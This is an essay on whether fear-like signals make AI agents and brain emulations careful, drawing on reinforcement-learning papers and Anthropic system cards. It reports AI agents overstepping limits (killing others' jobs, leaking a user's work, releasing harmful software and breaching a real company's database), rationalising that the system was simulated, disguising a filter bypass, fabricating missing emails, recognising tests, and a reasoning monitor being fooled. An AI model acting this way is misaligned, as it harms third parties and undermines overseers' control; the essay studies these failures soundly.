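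Even an emulation that agreed with Parfit might be terrified on a high ledge, since the threat response doesn't depend on philosophical argument. People often feel uneasy on a glass floor they know is solid. The emulation could perhaps get used to heights through practice, as people do, but it couldn't get used to dying, because a backup made before a fatal fall would contain no memory of it. The restarted copy would be as afraid of ledges as it was when the backup was made.

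An emulation restored from a backup made before a fall would have learned nothing from its mistake, and if it returned to the same ledge, it might well fall again. Somebody would have to tell it what had happened, and hearing about a fall it didn't remember would probably persuade it less than a painful memory of a near miss. Backups could therefore lead an emulation to repeat dangerous behaviour without making it any less fearful.

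Backups also reduce an emulation's instrumental reason to resist being switched off. If a restarted copy would achieve the goal with probability b, the gain from resisting falls from q × p × G to q × (p − b) × G. When b equals p, the gain is zero. The emulation would have more reason to protect its backups, and the people and machines that look after them, than to protect the running copy.

The greatest dangers to an emulation with backups would be different from ours. If three backups each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year only once in a million years on average. If one password could delete all three, and there was a 1% chance each year of someone stealing it, the risk of losing them all would be 10,000 times greater. A thief could also run a stolen copy against its will or make it suffer, and no backup would undo what that copy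 went through. Human fear circuits react readily to heights, snakes and angry faces, but there is no reason to expect them to react to a weak password. A faithful emulation might therefore be needlessly frightened of a virtual cliff and careless about the things most likely to harm it.

An emulation that drove too fast might kill a passenger who had no backup, while losing only the half day since its own last backup. The evidence from roads is fairly reassuring. In 2003, Cohen and Einav found that seat belt laws reduced deaths in the United States, and they found no significant sign that drivers who wore belts became more dangerous to others, although economists have long suspected that protection makes people careless in this way. But a seat belt protects a driver much less than a backup would. An emulation that stayed careful with its passenger would probably do so because it still cared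 about the passenger or feared the blame, and a faithful copy of a considerate driver should do both.

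## What makes present AI agents reckless or cautious

Nobody can yet observe how carefully a human emulation would behave, but people already use AI agents for real work. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that runs commands, edits files or uses websites to finish a task. These agents have no body, so they have no hunger or racing heart. If caution came only from a body, they should all be reckless, and changing their training should make little difference.

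### One shortcut

Suppose an agent can finish a job safely for a payoff of 1, or take a shortcut that usually works. The shortcut pays 10 with probability 0.98 and costs 400 with probability 0.02, perhaps because it sometimes deletes a customer's data. Its expected value is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 400 = 1.8

An agent that maximises expected value therefore takes the shortcut. A programmer could make it more cautious by subtracting a penalty of 100 times the probability of catastrophe. The penalty is 100 × 0.02 = 2, which lowers the shortcut's value to −0.2, so the agent chooses the safe route. This penalty serves part of the function of fear, and the agent needs only an estimate of the probability of catastrophe to compute it.

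But perhaps the agent took the shortcut because it misjudged the stakes. If the loss of the data really counts as 600, the shortcut is worth 9.8 − 12 = −2.2, and an agent with the right estimate would refuse it even without a penalty. Even a small error can lead to the wrong choice. The two routes are equally good when the loss is 440, so an agent that estimates the loss at 400 when it is really 450 wrongly takes the shortcut.

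The agent may also be wrong about its situation. Let q be the probability it gives to the data being real and not part of a test. With a loss of 600 and the penalty included, the shortcut is worth

9.8 − 14q

where 14 is the expected loss of 12 plus the penalty of 2. This is more than 1 whenever q is below about 0.63. An agent that puts q at 0.05 values the shortcut at 9.1, even though it knows the true stakes and has the penalty, because it multiplies both by a small number.

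Someone who saw only the agent's choice could not tell which of these faults was to blame.

### A learned danger signal

In the shortcut example, the programmer knew the probability of catastrophe. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Zachary Lipton and colleagues designed a program that learns to estimate that probability. They wanted to solve a problem with programs that learn by trial and error. Once such a program learns to avoid crashing a simulated car, it sees fewer and fewer crashes, gradually forgets what leads to them, and crashes again.

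Their program has two parts. One uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. The other, the fear model, gives each state s a score F(s) between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to lead to catastrophe within k moves. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last k states as examples of danger and the earlier ones as examples of safety. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of both. When the program enters a state, its reward becomes

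r − λF(s)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Because the program keeps the old danger examples, it can go on learning from them after the crashes stop.

Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples makes the fear model overestimate danger when danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of the states a program visits are dangerous, and that states of one kind are dangerous 2% of the time. Those states are about twice as common among the dangerous examples as among the safe ones, so a well-trained fear model would score them at about 2/3 instead of 0.02. In the shortcut example, a λ of just over 1.2 would then be enough to make the agent refuse. The extra caution is useful if the catastrophe is terrible but wasteful if it is minor.

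Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, applied this idea to environments where some states are fatal but give the program no feedback to learn from. Their fear signal comes from a neural network with a separate memory, loosely modelled on the early development of the amygdala. The program learned to avoid the fatal states and solved the environments. Changing the threshold at which the fear response became active produced a range of behaviours that they compare to generalised anxiety disorder. The comparison is loose, but a program whose fear response activates too easily may well fail to accomplish anything.

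These programs show that engineers can build avoidance without a heartbeat or hormones, but not that it would work for an agent that uses a company's computers. Lipton's fear model learns from catastrophes, which are harmless in a game, but no company would let an agent delete its database a few hundred times to learn not to.

### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man proposed, but did not build, robots with bodies that could be hurt. The robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors, so that they could be damaged and could detect the damage, and they would have to maintain homeostasis. Damasio and Man thought such a robot might develop something like feelings, and that outcomes would then matter to it.

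If the shortcut's loss of 400 falls on a customer and the robot counts only damage to its own body, the shortcut is worth 9.8 and the robot takes it. Man and Damasio saw this difficulty and suggested two provisional rules for a robot with feelings, that it should feel good and that it should feel empathy. Protecting other people would depend mostly on empathy, which is much harder to build than a soft skin.

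The interoceptive machine framework, proposed in 2026, extends similar ideas to AI more generally and would have systems monitor and regulate their own internal states. It too is a design proposal that does not test whether such systems do less harm. Researchers have built simpler agents that follow the homeostatic reward formula, and others that helped one another when their simulated needs were linked. These are useful first steps, but the agents lived in small artificial worlds and did not face choices like those of an agent with access to other people's files.

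### Reckless behaviour in Claude models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published detailed evidence of its own agents' misbehaviour in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on that model's abilities and safety. The *System Card* uses "reckless" for cases where the model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses the word loosely and does not generally mean to imply anything about how the model weighs risks. The word therefore describes the model's behaviour and does not establish whether the model lacks anything like fear.

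In one case, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, an early version posted a user's internal technical work on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents like these in its internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions.

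Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its makers wanted, but also probably the riskiest. The model's system card compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains. A model can become both more cautious and more dangerous if it has fewer accidents but each one is much worse. For example, if a new model causes damage in 0.3% of jobs instead of the old model's 1%, but each accident is five times as bad, the expected damage per job rises by half, because 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

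### Whether the rate has fallen

In one test in the April card, Anthropic had Mythos Preview take over a half-finished job under time pressure, with nobody to consult and a strong incentive to do something destructive. Another AI model simulated the computer's responses. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time. In another 0.5% of cases it was "ineffective", for example because it gave up without looking for a safe solution. Both rates matter because a model that refused every job would never destroy anything.

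*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure is the sum of the two rates above. Because each figure combines both kinds of failure, they do not show how much less destructive the models became.

Anthropic's second test started from records of real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive. The testers cut each record just before the destructive action and had the model being tested choose the next action. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. These rates are high because the testers picked sessions in which a model had already acted destructively.

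The improvement did not continue smoothly. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a similar test in which the model could take up to eight further actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to be destructive, but its actions tended to affect more people's work, and both models did worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this "an apparent regression". The June test used different sessions and a different scoring method, so its results can't be compared directly with April's.

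Another test in the June card gave models impossible tasks, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. An overeager model might write the missing email itself and send it instead of reporting the problem. Mythos 5 was slightly more overeager than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Changing the written instructions at the start of the task reduced this behaviour, so instructions can produce some of the caution that people might expect to require fear.

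### Knowing that something is off-limits

A model that causes damage may not have noticed the danger. To check for this, Anthropic used a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In some cases, the activity indicated that Mythos 5 was aware at the time that it was doing something it shouldn't. In one example, the model's instructions ruled out direct internet access. In its written reasoning, the model presented its next step as a check of whether the network was reachable, but the tool's output described the step as a trick to get past the filter.

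Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes makes things up. It is best at showing which ideas the model associates with its situation, and those ideas may not have influenced what the model did. If the finding is right, however, knowing that an action is forbidden doesn't always stop the model from taking it. In that respect, the model is a little like the brain-damaged gamblers who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

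Awareness that an action is forbidden may need to be strong to prevent it. The April card describes an experiment on an internal feature, a pattern of activity that researchers associated with unsafe and risky code. They changed the feature's strength in an episode where the model was searching for login details it had not been given. When they weakened it, the model stopped considering the search and tried ordinary methods, and when they strengthened it, the model was more likely to refuse and say that the task was unsafe. In some other situations, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, and only a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that a weak signal brings the forbidden idea to mind, while a strong one also brings the associated disapproval.

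### Emotion-like patterns

Anthropic's researchers have also looked for patterns that correspond to emotions. They recorded a model's internal activity on stories whose characters felt a particular emotion, and extracted the pattern that set those stories apart. The result is an emotion vector, v. They could then "steer" the model by adding some of this vector to its activity h:

h(new) = h + αv

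where α sets the strength. Steering makes it possible to test whether a pattern affects behaviour or merely accompanies it.

In the April card, Anthropic reports steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview just before it would have done something destructive. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model reason less and do more damage, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active on average before destructive actions than before the model paused to think.

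This is some of the best evidence that something like fear could make an AI agent safer. It also indicates that the agent wouldn't need a body to have it. Before Anthropic trained the model to be an assistant, it had learned mainly to predict text, and the emotion vectors were already about as active as they were afterward, so the model probably acquired them from human writing.

Unpleasant emotions may not be necessary to make a model cautious. Vectors for being perfectionist, cautious or analytical also increased reasoning and reduced damage. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think. If so, the pause is what helps, and a builder could encourage it without putting the model in a state like fear. The experiments don't show whether the model feels anything.

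### Incidents on the real internet

Later in 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computers without permission during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error let them reach the real internet.

In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used login details that one of the computers leaked to enter a real company's database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. Throughout the incident, the model mostly wrote that it was in a simulation.

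Anthropic at first mostly took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks it should not have used what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed. In its later assessment, Anthropic faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

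Several experiments tried to separate an honest mistake from these faults. One found that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system but rarely did so while working on the task. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each computer response from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%.

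The testers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. At one point in the task, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with these hints, up from about 11% without them. But it still went beyond the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. When a message stated outright that the computer was on the public internet, the model never released the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to release it.

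The failure of the hints may be only weak evidence against a false belief. An agent that values the shortcut at 9.8 − 14q makes the same choice at q = 0.05 and at q = 0.5, and switches only when q exceeds 0.63. The hints could therefore have made Mythos 5 much less sure that it was in a simulation without making it stop. Continuing would still be reckless, just as it would be reckless to fire a gun at someone when you are 50% sure it is loaded.

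Mythos 5 also never tested systematically whether the internet was real. Even an agent with no fear at all has reason to check. With the true loss of 600 and no penalty, an agent that puts q at 0.3 values the shortcut at 9.8 − 12 × 0.3 = 6.2. If it could find out first, it would take the shortcut when the data were fake and the safe route when they were real, for an average of

0.7 × 9.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.16

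Checking is therefore worth 0.96, almost as much as the whole safe route. An agent that doesn't check is making a mistake by its own standards, unless it gives almost no weight to the possible harm or is already nearly certain.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth were different because false beliefs explain much of what the models did. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, though in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. Still, both models were too ready to accept a belief that let them continue.

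### Missing fear, training or false belief

The incidents are hard to explain by a complete lack of aversion to harm, because Mythos 5 mostly stopped once it learned for certain that the internet was real. A model indifferent to real victims would have had no reason to stop. Mythos 5's aversion seems to have been too weak, or too easy to argue away, while there was any room for doubt.

When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had since done three more turns of its own work. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". In people, a racing heart or persistent pain may help counter such momentum by keeping a danger in mind. A programmer could do something similar for a model by repeating the reminder before every action.

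Training that rewards finishing tasks is another plausible cause. For the April card, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the same model before its later training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased the most during this training. In some cases the researchers traced bad behaviour to training examples that rewarded something very similar. But destructive actions became modestly less common over the same training, so rewards for finishing can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain, because it is hard to define normal behaviour for a model that has not yet learned to be an assistant.

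Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in training, but did not find that it became more common as training went on and could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it.

These explanations can be combined. Training might teach a model to value finishing, which could make it favour beliefs that let it finish, and those beliefs would then switch off whatever aversion to harm it had. I think the evidence fits this combination better than missing fear alone. The evidence also suggests that adding a fear penalty would not be enough if the agent could convince itself that there was no danger.

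An external danger signal might be harder for an agent to argue away, but only if it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped the incident.

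### Fewer reckless acts without a body

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models also showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic had not given them a body or anything like hunger or pain, and it thinks changes in training probably explain much of the decrease in biased reasoning.

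This is good evidence that an AI agent can become less reckless without a body, at least in the situations Anthropic tested. A body could still be useful, because the newer models often failed and some form of internal regulation might reduce those failures. The evidence has little bearing on a copied human brain, whose caution depends on circuits that normally receive signals from a body.

A lower rate also does not mean that the models care more about people, since a model may have learned only to recognise the kinds of situation in which its makers test it. According to the April card, in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview's internal activity showed signs that it was considering the possibility that it was being tested. In the simulated incident, the newer models did harmful things only after writing, correctly, that the environment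 was simulated. Even the 30% is therefore difficult to interpret, because it may include models that would have stopped on the real internet and others that would have persuaded themselves that it was fake.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products, often with other Claude models as judges. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate the incidents. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

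Researchers could test whether a simulated body makes an agent more cautious by training three versions of the same agent. One would have to keep internal variables in balance, another would have a learned danger penalty, and the third would get extra training in careful behaviour. The researchers would then give all three unfamiliar shortcuts that could harm others but not the agent. If the first version did no better than the others, its simulated body would be making it careful only about harm to itself.
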